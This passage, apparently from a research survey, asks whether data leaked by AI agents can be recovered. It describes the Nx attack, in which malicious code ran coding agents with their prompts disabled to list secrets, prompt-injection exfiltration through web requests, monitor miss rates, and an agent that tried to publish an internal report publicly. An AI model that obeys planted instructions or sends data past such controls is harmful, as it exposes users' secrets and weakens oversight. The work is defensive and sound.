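GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* describes how hard it is to recall a leaked file, even from colleagues. Programmers keep code in repositories, which store every past version, and each member of a team usually works on a complete copy. If someone adds a confidential file by mistake, the owner can rewrite the repository's history to remove it, but the copies on other people's computers still contain it. Each colleague has to clean up their own copy, and one who forgets can put the file back with their next routine update. The rewrite can also draw attention to the file, because anyone with an old copy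 can compare it with the new history and quickly find what the owner removed. Strangers may also have made copies on GitHub. The owner has to ask them to delete those copies, and GitHub can't provide their contact details.

### Leaks that nobody notices

An owner who doesn't notice a leak won't look for a remedy. Anthropic warns that when planted text makes an agent leak data, the log "just shows a successful, authorized API call", and there is no later signal to find.

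If the log records where each request went and what it contained, an investigator who suspects a leak can search it for unfamiliar addresses. But someone needs a reason to look, and this search would not have found the attack on Claude Cowork, which used a familiar address.

Containing an agent can also hide it from a company's security team. The first version of Cowork ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the user's own, and companies that evaluated it asked why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. Attackers who break into a company's systems may also destroy evidence, and according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, nearly all major ransomware gangs tamper with the records that investigators rely on.

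### Which kinds of information have a remedy

If a company does notice a leak, its options depend mainly on what the information is for:

| Information | What the owner can do | What the outsider still has |
|---|---|---|
| Password or login token | Cancel it and issue a new one | Anything taken before the cancellation |
| Price of a planned purchase | Change the plan or announce it early | A price that soon stops mattering |
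| Health record | Pay damages | The diagnosis |
| Private messages | Explain or apologise | The words |
| Source code | Fix the weaknesses it reveals, or sue over its use | A working copy |

A credential, such as a password or a login token, is valuable only for the access it gives, and whoever issued it can end that access by revoking it. Suppose an agent leaks the password to the office worker's mailbox at nine o'clock and the IT staff revoke it at ten. The old password is then worthless, and a new one can replace it. But if a thief read her mail in between, those messages have leaked too, and nobody can revoke them.

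Narrower credentials reduce that second loss. Cowork's virtual machine gets a single-session token with limited rights, and revoking it doesn't affect the user's own login.

Some secrets lose their value over time. In its guidelines on data breaches, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives the example of a list of customers who have stopped their deliveries while on holiday. Criminals could use the list to find empty houses, but it is of little use once the customers are home. The company can't get the list back, but it can warn the customers, who can ask a neighbour to watch the house. The purchase price in the office example will also stop being sensitive, but if a rival uses it before then to outbid the company, the company may lose the deal for good.

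Leaked encrypted copies can become more dangerous with time. The EDPB warns that encryption that experts consider adequate now may be outdated in a few years, and an outsider who kept a copy could then read it. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though they saw no immediate threat to the public.

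Leaked health information doesn't expire and can't be replaced. If an agent tells a team that a colleague has epilepsy, the employer can discipline anyone who misuses the information, but the team will still know about the diagnosis. Much the same is true of private messages. If an employee's agent forwards her complaints about her manager to him, she can explain herself, but he will already have read them.

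When source code leaks, the company that owns it loses exclusive control of it. This loss is easy to underrate because the company keeps full use of the original. It can fix security flaws that outsiders might find in the code and replace any passwords the code contains, but it can't stop an outsider's copy from working.

The harm from a leak can depend on who receives the information. The EDPB notes that disclosing a name and address is ordinarily unlikely to cause much damage, but that disclosing an adoptive parent's address to the birth parent could have very severe consequences. The family could move house, but that is an expensive and only partial remedy.

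An agent may also leak several kinds of information at once, since a mailbox can contain a password, a deal price and a colleague's sick note. The company has to find out what was in the leaked text before it knows which remedies it has.

### How often people revoke leaked credentials

GitHub advises users to revoke or replace a leaked credential first, because that may solve the problem without rewriting the repository's history. Its support staff help remove sensitive data from the site only if they judge that changing the credentials can't deal with the risk.

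Many owners never take this step. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code on GitHub for leaked credentials and sells tools for managing them, goes back to test whether the ones it found still work. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives these results for credentials that worked when the company found them:

| Year of the leak | Share still valid |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
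| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

GitGuardian last tested the 2022 group in January 2026. A year earlier, nearly 70% of that group still worked. Owners who act seem to do so fairly soon. About 23% of the credentials from 2025 had already stopped working, compared with about 36% of those from 2022, whose owners had three more years to act. The table compares different groups of credentials, so it only roughly suggests that a credential still valid after its first year will probably stay valid for several more.

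GitGuardian blames the difficulty of replacing credentials. The same credential may be in several repositories and build systems, and with suppliers. Changing it can bring down a live service, which is why many teams don't replace it. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in alarming figures, and it estimates that about a tenth of working credentials give access to little of importance. The figures also cover only credentials that software can test automatically. Even so, these credentials leaked in public, so their owners had a good chance of finding out. Owners are much less likely to find out when an agent sends a credential to an attacker's private server.

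Coding agents may be adding to the problem. GitGuardian found 28.6 million new credentials in public code in 2025, 34% more than the year before, and another 24,008 in configuration files for MCP. Changes written with Claude Code leaked credentials at about twice the average rate, although that doesn't prove the agent was at fault, since people also choose what to publish.

Revocation works much better when the issuer does it. In a joint study with Google, GitGuardian traced leaked private keys, including some that websites use to prove their identity, and sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations. Fewer than 10% responded. The researchers then contacted the certificate authorities, which vouch for those websites, and the remaining certificates were soon invalid. By default, Google Cloud disables a customer's service account key as soon as it detects that the key is exposed. This may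 interrupt whatever depends on the key, but an outage is easier to repair than a theft of data.

### The attack on Nx

Nx, a tool for building software, is installed about six million times a week. In August 2025 attackers stole the token that its maintainers used to publish new versions, and on 26 August they published malicious ones. These stayed available for four hours, according to *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' own account, written by Strumpflohner. Then npm, the service that distributes Nx, removed them and revoked all the project's publishing tokens.

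On machines that installed a malicious version, the code collected login tokens and uploaded them to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. It also ran AI coding tools on those machines, including Claude and Gemini, with their approval prompts switched off, and instructed them to list files that might hold secrets.

The AI tools contributed fairly little to the attack. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) found that the malicious code tried to use them on 366 machines but got a list from only 95, partly because some of the tools refused. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the security company Wiz, found fewer than 100 working secrets in the roughly 20,000 files that the attackers obtained this way. Most of the damage came from login tokens, which the malicious code took directly, without help from AI.

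In all, GitGuardian found 2,349 distinct credentials in the public repositories, about half of which still worked when it checked. The attack then unfolded over several days:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 August, 9:00 | GitHub disabled the repositories, which had been public for about eight hours |
| 28 August, morning | Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked |
| 28 August, 16:00, to 29 August, 2:00 | Attackers used the tokens to make victims' private repositories public |
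| 29 August, evening | Almost 80% of the tokens still worked |
| By 30 August, evening | GitHub had revoked tokens in bulk, and about 5% still worked |
| From 31 August, evening | Attackers used two accounts to publish over 500 repositories from one organisation |

Disabling the repositories didn't undo the leak. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) concluded that eight hours had been long enough for the attackers and others to download everything, and that victims should treat the data as public. It advised them to replace every token and move any cryptocurrency to new wallets, because nobody can revoke a wallet.

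Revoking the tokens before the second wave would have made a large difference. GitHub had about 31 hours between the takedown and the start of that wave, but it didn't revoke the tokens in bulk until more than half a day after the wave had ended. By then attackers had published private repositories from at least 480 accounts. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these repositories. GitGuardian counted 10,767, containing 82,901 credentials, of which 11,168 were still valid. GitHub could have repaired the original leak by revoking the tokens, but it couldn't make the published source code and credentials secret again.

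Google Cloud describes an attack on a company that began when an employee's code editor updated its Nx plugin and malicious code stole a GitHub token. Within 72 hours the attackers had used the token to gain full control of the company's Amazon cloud account. They copied files, destroyed production servers and databases, and made all the company's internal repositories public. The company noticed after three days and quickly shut them out. Because the leaked token let the attackers delete data, this case complicates any comparison between disclosure and deletion.

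Few victims knew in time to protect themselves. The Nx maintainers posted warnings in the public repositories they found, but these repositories were often in employees' own accounts, where their employers had no logs. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations directly, and the vast majority said they had not heard of the attack. Companies are even less likely to notice a leak to a private server than one on a public website.

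Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises* reports that Shai-Hulud, a self-copying program that spread through npm packages in mid-September, got into further projects with still-valid tokens that victims of the Nx attack had never replaced. The Nx maintainers have since stopped publishing with a stored token, so that there is none to steal.

### What the law can repair

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company that leaks personal data must tell its regulator unless the leak is unlikely to put people at risk. The company has 72 hours to do this from when it becomes aware of the breach, so the deadline never starts if nobody notices the leak.

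The EDPB is more lenient about some mistakes. If an agent emails customer records to the wrong department or to a long-standing supplier, the company can ask the recipient to return or destroy them. If the company knows the recipient well enough to reasonably expect it to comply, the EDPB allows the company to consider it "trusted". The risk may then be so low that the company needn't notify anyone, even if the recipient has opened the file. The EDPB still counts this as a breach, and the company must keep a record of it.

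This is the closest thing to recalling a leak in the guidelines, and it depends on trusting the recipient, because the company can't prove that every copy is gone. It doesn't help when the recipient is a stranger who planted instructions in an email. The EDPB also advises companies to consider how permanent the consequences are, because long-lasting effects may make a breach more serious.

American courts have often treated the loss of a trade secret as irreparable harm, which is harm that money can't make good. A court will normally order someone to stop before a trial only if waiting would cause such harm. In FMC v. Taiwan Tainan Giant (1984), a federal appeals court wrote that a trade secret once lost is "lost forever". The same court qualified this in Faiveley v. Wabtec (2009), reasoning that damages will often be a complete remedy if a rival wants only to profit from the secret and won't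 spread it further. A court order can keep a leak from growing when the owner knows who has the secret, but it can do little about an unknown attacker or a secret that is already public.

The US Supreme Court was less concerned about disclosure in Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter (2009). Norman Carpenter, a former shift supervisor, claimed that Mohawk had fired him after he reported that it employed undocumented immigrants. The trial judge ordered the company to hand over information about Carpenter's meeting with its lawyer. Mohawk wanted to appeal immediately, arguing that an appeal after the trial would come too late to keep that meeting confidential. The Court ruled that a later appeal is generally enough, because if the order was wrong, an appeals court could cancel the verdict and order a new trial that excluded the confidential material and any evidence derived from it.

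Mohawk is good authority that a court can repair a disclosure, but the repair is narrow. Carpenter's lawyers would still know what they had read. The remedy works because a judge can keep the information out of the new trial, much as GitHub can stop a token from opening an account. Nobody can similarly control how a rival preparing a bid, or a patient's colleagues, use what they have learned.

### What is left of premise 3

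Premise 3 is correct as worded, since none of these remedies takes information back from an outsider. But some leaks can still be repaired. Someone who controls what the information gives access to, or the place where it would do harm, can make it useless if they learn of the leak and act before the outsider does.

That proviso makes leaked credentials hard to rate in advance. *Can You Undo It?* puts anything sent to an outsider in its least reversible class, with no exception for credentials. When an agent sends a token, nobody knows whether the issuer will cancel it before an attacker uses it, and an attacker who does may reach source code or medical files that later revocation can't protect. If the issuer cancels the token within minutes, the rating looks too strict in hindsight. If the agent sends the medical files themselves, the rating is correct from the start.

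## How oversight based on reversibility handles information flows

Premise 4 is that oversight based on reversibility gives reading its lowest rating. This holds for the definitions in *Can You Undo It?*, under which an ordinary read belongs in class R0, for calls with no effect. A low rating for reads does little harm if the same scheme stops the agent before it sends out what it has read. Several groups have published figures on how often this happens.

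### Why people supervise agents this way

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI models that write, protect and attack software, calls reversibility the most important test of how freely an agent may act, because it "converts an error into a cost". For example, if an agent wrongly blocks a customer's internet address and the block expires after an hour, the company loses an hour of that customer's business. The company can estimate such losses in advance and decide whether the agent's speed justifies them.

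Under Ghanem's scheme, an accountable person approves a set of reversible actions beforehand. The agent can take those actions without asking, but waits for approval before taking any others. This suits emergencies that leave no time to consult anyone, such as when a computer is sending out stolen data and the agent needs to cut it off.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that can take only reversible measures without human authorisation, such as isolating an email or ending a live session, and must supply a script that undoes each one. A person must approve wiping data or destroying a login credential. That rule could slow the response to a leak like the one at Nx, where cancelling the stolen tokens sooner would have prevented much of the damage. The agent could end the thief's session at once, but the credential would stay valid until a person approved destroying it.

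Advice for other kinds of agent is similar. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), on agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, recommends confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. It also recommends explicit oversight for external messages and for handling credentials. Shi and DiFranzo propose concentrating human attention before changes that are hard to reverse, and add that a "read-only step may need no interruption".

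Reversibility is only one of Ghanem's five criteria, along with how much harm a mistake would do, how urgent the decision is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence the action's inputs. Someone who applied all five would treat some reads differently from others. A message from a stranger fails the last test because the stranger wrote it. If opening the message passed the other four, the agent could still open it without a prompt, but only within limits a person had set, and somebody would later audit a sample of its actions.

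### What Anthropic found in a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated how often agents take actions that can't be undone. The researchers had Claude assess a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which other firms' software uses its models. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. One example was sending an email to a customer.

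Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently of human instructions the agent seemed to be working. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores. These are some of the groups they published:

| What the agent was doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building disguised ways to steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
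| Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Monitoring email and alerting staff to urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |

Anthropic believes that many of the apparent thefts were safety tests. Looking up a medical record changes nothing, yet it scored higher for risk than changing a live website. A general judgement of risk evidently reflects how sensitive the information is, which a test of reversibility leaves out.

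The low score for monitoring email is harder to defend. Such an agent reads private messages and takes in text from strangers, so it meets two of Willison's three conditions for data theft. Whether it meets the third depends on what else it can do. Claude could see the context of each call, but the researchers had no reliable way to link separate requests into a session, so they could not follow what an agent later did with the mail. A web request that carries a secret can also look much like one that doesn't, so the 0.8% figure is a poor guide to how often agents leak data.

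The same study found that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are watching the work and stepping in when needed. This is a sensible way to supervise edits, because a user who notices a bad one can stop the agent and restore the file. It works much less well for leaks, because a single call can send the data before anyone can interrupt.

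### How one registry rates 536 tools

*Can You Undo It?* comes with a registry that assigns a class to each of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers:

| Class | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 333 | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | 115 | 21.5% |

Most of the tools are at either end of the scale, and only 88 are in the three classes between. Like the MCP hints, the classes don't measure confidentiality.

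For 481 of the tools, the researchers compared these ratings with the tools' own hints. Ten tools rated R4, about a tenth of the 98 irreversible tools in the comparison, had hints that marked them as read-only. An application that relied on the hints could run all ten without prompting the user. Overall, relying on the hints would remove the prompt from 20 tools that need one according to the registry, and add a prompt to 41 that don't.

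These disagreements don't show which label is right. The researchers drafted the registry's ratings with help from AI, and the only reviewer was Sufi, one of the paper's two authors. An AI also proposed the review ratings, most of which Sufi approved in batches. Sufi's ratings matched the registry for 75 of 148 tools and were higher for 67. Of the 34 tools in the review that the registry had placed in R0, Sufi moved three to R2 and three to R4. The review included every tool from the two rarest classes, so its match rate of about half doesn't apply to the registry as a whole. But the review suggests that people who use the same definitions can disagree about what counts as "no effect".

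### Replaying recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi also tested their scheme on logs of 2,158 agent runs. About half came from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shavit used, and the rest from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. The agent encountered planted instructions in 949 runs, and the other 1,209 contained no attack.

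The researchers counted an approval point in each log wherever a given rule would have required the agent to ask the user for permission. They did not rerun the agents, so the count continues to the end of the log even though a real refusal might have changed everything the agent did next.

Their simplest comparison rule requires approval for every change and allows every read. Their own scheme uses the five classes and adds a session guard that records whether the agent has read any data. Once it has, the guard raises the class to R4 for every call that could send data out, unless all the destinations are on an approved list. In the replay, that list was empty, and opening a web page counted as a call that could send data out.

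The attacker's goal was achieved in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could identify the action responsible:

| Rule | Attack actions that would trigger a prompt (of 29) | Prompts in the 1,209 attack-free runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Five classes, web visits treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |
| Five classes with the session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
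| Earlier version, every web visit rated R4 | 29 | 1,911 |

The session guard caught all 29 attack actions, while the read/write rule caught 18 (62%). The guard needed nine more prompts, an increase of less than half a percent. All 11 extra catches depended on treating a web visit as a possible way for data to leave. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reads, the five classes caught the same 18 actions as the read/write rule and needed only four fewer prompts.

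The small overall increase in prompts understates how many the guard adds in the setting where it helps. All 11 extra catches came from AgentDojo's chat setting, where the read/write rule produced 34 prompts in the 21 attack-free runs and the guard produced 47, or 38% more. The guard produced four fewer prompts in the office setting, so the net increase was nine. The customer-service runs account for 1,819 of the read/write rule's 1,895 prompts, and the guard produced the same number in each of those runs. A telephone company might therefore not notice the guard, while a team whose agents chat and browse could see a third more prompts, though 21 runs is a small sample.

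The perfect score also excludes 18 successful attacks because the researchers could not tie them to a particular action. Eleven of those were in the chat setting too. The result is good evidence that web visits deserve attention, but weak evidence about how many attacks the guard would catch elsewhere.

The guard does not restrict reading. In the office example, the agent could open the stranger's message and the one about the purchase, but the guard would then stop it from fetching the stranger's page. The guard would also stop the fetch if the agent had read only the canteen menu, because it records that the agent has read something but not how sensitive the material was.

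The approved list is another weak point, because the attacks on Claude Cowork and Superhuman both sent data out through addresses that a company would probably have approved.

### How many prompts lead to a refusal

An attack caught in the replay produces a permission prompt, and the person who sees it can still approve the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people refuse. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

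If people paid no more attention to the session guard's prompts than the testers did to theirs, they would stop about four of the 29 attack actions, compared with two or three of the 18 under the read/write rule. This is a rough illustration, since the testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the consequences, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts. But it suggests that the difference between 18 and 29 matters less than it seems unless somebody reads the prompts.

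Both rules would interrupt users often. Of the 770 attack-free runs in which the agent completed its task, only 119 would have finished without a prompt under the guard, and 118 under the read/write rule.

### Destruction and exfiltration in auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to avoid most of these prompts. One group of its default rules is titled "Destroy or exfiltrate". Anthropic defines this group as actions that cause irreversible loss, such as overwriting a project's history, deleting cloud storage in bulk and sending internal data outside. These rules treat a leak as the same kind of loss as destroyed data, even though the owner still has the original.

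Anthropic has since made the rule on leaks stricter. It says the classifier should now never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Anthropic also used a scale from 0 to 10 to grade the harm in Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Its example of a 0 is overwriting a scratch file, and its example of a 7 is deleting rows from a live database. Its example of a 10, which means company-wide and irreversible harm, is leaking a company's entire source code. A developer can therefore put reversible changes at the bottom of a scale without putting disclosure there too. But the examples differ in size as well as kind, so they don't prove that Anthropic considers every leak worse than every deletion.

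The classifier missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of real cases of overreach. These rates can't show whether it handles leaks better than other dangers, because some of the real cases were themselves leaks. The 17% is also imprecise because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested auto mode with artificial attacks that included data theft. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public or private, and rules for handling sensitive data. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so neither figure applies to ordinary use.

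An incident inside the company shows why the destination matters. Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this and asked the user what to do. A rule based only on the report's contents could not have distinguished the internal upload from the public one.

Auto mode treats disclosure as seriously as destruction. Ordinary file reads skip the classifier, so it normally checks for disclosure only when the agent is about to send something.

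### What rollback can restore

Some developers try to make more actions reversible so that the agent has to ask less often. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes software that saves a copy of a file or setting before the agent overwrites or deletes it. By default, the accompanying program keeps up to 100 copies for up to 30 days, and the user can restore one with a command. The paper states that "No action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible".

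That statement depends on how far the system's control extends. Fokou accepts that a sent email, a published message or a call to another company's service may be impossible to reverse, and recommends human approval for such actions. To prevent leaks, a separate mechanism labels sensitive data and tracks it, because each step of a leak can look harmless by itself. The design's sample policy allows reads in the user's working folder and blocks access to folders that hold login keys.

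In Fokou's tests, the program blocked 98.9% of 280 attack cases under its default settings. That figure measures the checks that run before an action, not whether a user could recover from the attacks that got through. The saved copies would not help a user undo a leak.

*POLAR* looks for a way back before the agent acts. A person first lists which of the agent's tools can undo which others. When the agent proposes a change, the software searches this list for a sequence of steps that would reverse it and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step:

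$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

Here π is the sequence and u is a step in it. A step that exactly reverses the change scores w, the list author's confidence in the entry. A step that only compensates for the change scores w × (1 − the share lost). For example, a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 give a score of 0.81, which just passes the threshold of 0.80. An outside effect scores 0, so it never passes.

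This check covers only tools that change something. An agent could look up any number of customer records without triggering it, and probably fetch web pages too, unless the list's author had classed fetching as a change. But shop returns count as outside effects. In one set of simulated shop tasks, the software refused 150 times to let the model gpt-oss-120B return delivered items, although returns are a normal customer request. The model's average score for completing those tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

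Across six models and three industries, the check improved task scores in 8 of 18 combinations. Most of the clear gains were in airline tasks with weaker models. In those cases, a stripped-down version that refused almost every change gained 0.087, about as much as the full version's 0.080, so searching for a way to undo changes may have added little beyond caution. The scores also don't measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

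Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, studied what happens when a user rewinds an agent to an earlier point. Rewinding can't undo what the agent has already done elsewhere, as Google's documentation for its agent toolkit warns developers. The researchers had an agent make a payment at a simulated bank, then rewound it to just before the payment. In all ten trials the agent paid again, and because it wrote the second request slightly differently, the bank accepted it as new. In ten trials without rewinding, the agent never paid twice.

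*Safe to Resume?* (2026) surveys 12 agent frameworks, none of which guaranteed that a call would take effect only once. It also lists newer systems that address parts of the problem. AgentRewind saves an agent's context together with its working environment, while Atomix and Cordon address when it is safe to let an effect reach the outside world.

Zheng and colleagues propose a log of irreversible calls that survives a rewind, though they have not yet tested it. Such a log could help after a leak, because rewinding does not retrieve the secret and may erase the agent's record of sending it. The owner of a leaked password needs that record to know to cancel it. But the log would contain the call only if the software had recognised it as irreversible, so it would miss a leak through a web request that the software classed as a read.

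### Whether reversibility is the wrong test

Most oversight systems based on reversibility rate reading as harmless or don't check it at all. They treat disclosure strictly when they recognise it, but their usual failure is not recognising a web request as disclosure.

Most of the improvement in the replay came from a better rating for one kind of call, web visits. The earlier version of the scheme, which rated every web visit R4, caught the same 29 attack actions as the session guard with only seven more prompts, and it did so without taking account of what the agent had read. The replay therefore only partly supports critics of these schemes, who tend to blame the practice of rating one call at a time.

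The record of earlier reads also lets the agent browse freely until it opens something private. Without that record, a rule must either stop every web visit to an unapproved site or allow them all. The record saved few prompts in the replay, perhaps because the agents had usually read some data before they went online. It should save more for an agent that spends hours on web research and only occasionally opens a company file.

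A reversibility test is also incomplete because it doesn't account for how sensitive the data is or who is entitled to it. A session guard with that information could let the agent continue after reading the canteen menu but stop it after it had opened a customer database. The guard would still not need to interrupt the read, since none of the 11 extra catches in the replay required a prompt before the agent opened the user's own files or messages.

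## Controls on where information may go

Unlike the session guard, information-flow control records how sensitive data is and who may see it. It attaches rules to data after the agent has read it and checks each outgoing call against them, whether or not anyone could undo the call.

### Labels that follow the data

The idea of controlling where information may go comes from military computing in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation, gave files and programs levels such as "secret" and set two main rules. A program can't read anything above its own level or write to anything below it. The second rule guards against a program that its user runs in good faith but that copies secrets to a place where others can read them. An agent controlled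 by planted instructions is such a program.

Dorothy Denning generalised this in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). In her model, data and destinations have labels, and data may flow only to a destination with a label at least as strict. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the least strict label that is at least as strict as both, so a paragraph that draws on a public report and a secret one is secret.

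Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents in a Microsoft design called FIDES. Each piece of data has two labels. One lists the people who may read it, and the other records whether an untrusted source could have influenced it. If the agent derives z from x and y, only people who may read both may read z:

$$\text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

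The agent may send z to a set of recipients R only if all of them are on that list:

$$R \subseteq \text{readers}(z)$$

### The office agent under a flow rule

Suppose the finance director emailed the office worker about the planned purchase. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, so only the director and the worker may read this one. Only the worker and the stranger may read the stranger's message. Fetching a page counts as sending data to whoever runs the site.

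| What is in the agent's context | Who may read it | Fetch the stranger's page? | Email the director? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The canteen menu, which is public | Everyone | Yes | Yes |
| The message about the purchase | Worker, director | No | Yes |
| That message and the stranger's | Worker | No | No |

The rule stops the leak without requiring a prompt before any read. If the agent has read only the menu, the rule also lets it fetch the page, which the session guard would have blocked. Reading can still restrict the agent under this rule, because each new message can shorten the list of people it may write to. A scheme that rates each call separately can't represent this effect.

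In the last row, the agent can't write to the director about the director's own message, because it has also opened an email that the director never received. Even a note about lunch would fail the check. Security researchers call this problem label creep.

### How FIDES hides data from the agent

FIDES limits label creep by keeping some data out of the context. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents.

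Suppose the worker asks the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The main model requests the emails but receives only the names of the variables that hold them. It calls a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the emails, then sends the colleague the variable that holds the summary. An instruction planted in one of the emails could corrupt the summary, but it couldn't change the recipient, because it never reached the model that chose the recipient.

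Some tasks depend on what the emails say. For example, the main model may need a yes or no from the second model on whether an email contains a meeting request. A single yes or no is unlikely to hijack an agent, so a policy may let the main model act on it.

Two rules apply when the agent calls a tool. The first is that no untrusted text may have influenced the decision to take an important action. The second is that data may go only to permitted readers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which builds on FIDES, lets an outgoing call through if it satisfies either rule. Costa and colleagues defend this kind of exception by arguing that a breach of the second rule in a trusted context "can be assumed to be intentional". But an agent can also break that rule by mistake. For example, an agent that has read only the company's own trusted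 files may still include a rival's prices in an email to a supplier. Requiring both rules would block that email if the prices were labelled correctly, but it would also block more legitimate work.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks. They counted 152 successful attacks against an agent with no defence and none against FIDES. The table shows the share of tasks each version completed when not under attack. The "Rules alone" version applies the same flow rules but hides nothing.

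| Setting | No defence | Rules alone | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Hiding data let the agent do some of the work that the rules had blocked, though not in the travel tasks, where the rules blocked little and the model often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's average lead over rules alone rose from 8 percentage points to 16. Many of the remaining failures were by design. Several banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid.

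The perfect security score depends on the labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. No company has a list of future attacks to label from, so the result shows how well the rules work when the labels are right.

### How CaMeL commits to a plan

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, has the agent write its whole plan before it reads any untrusted text. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program. When the program needs to interpret untrusted text, it passes the text to a second model that has no tools. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and checks a security policy before each tool call. A policy might forbid emailing private data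 to anyone not entitled to it.

For the office worker's Monday request, the program would collect the unread messages, have the second model summarise them, and display the result. It would contain no web request, and the stranger's email couldn't add one. Planted text could still change the data the program handles or which branch it runs, and the policies exist to catch leaks that result.

According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL and FIDES reduced the share of completed AgentDojo tasks by up to 30% in the original tests. Later tests suggest that the security results were sound but that the reduction in completed tasks can be larger.

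*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 attack-free tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to the benchmark, which may have reduced the number of tasks it completed. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. This loss matters for confidentiality because the policies, not the fixed plan, determine who may receive private data.

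Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL's fixed plan with five models, leaving its policies off. They divided AgentDojo's tasks among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks per model. On average, CaMeL cut the attackers' success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Much of that drop came from the older GPT-4.1, for which the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. Without CaMeL, only 1.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL had little left to prevent for the strongest models on this benchmark. But AgentDojo's attacks don't adapt to the defence, and every frontier model still has failures on harder tests. A low failure rate on known attacks doesn't guarantee protection against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which a fixed plan provides.

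The researchers tested CaMeL on a second benchmark, in which several agents answer questions about industrial equipment. It reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Most of the failures occurred because the agent had settled on a plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected result can look something else up, but CaMeL can only follow the branches it wrote into its plan.

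*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for an agent operating a computer's screen contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 on the AgentDojo benchmark.

### Gaps in the guarantees

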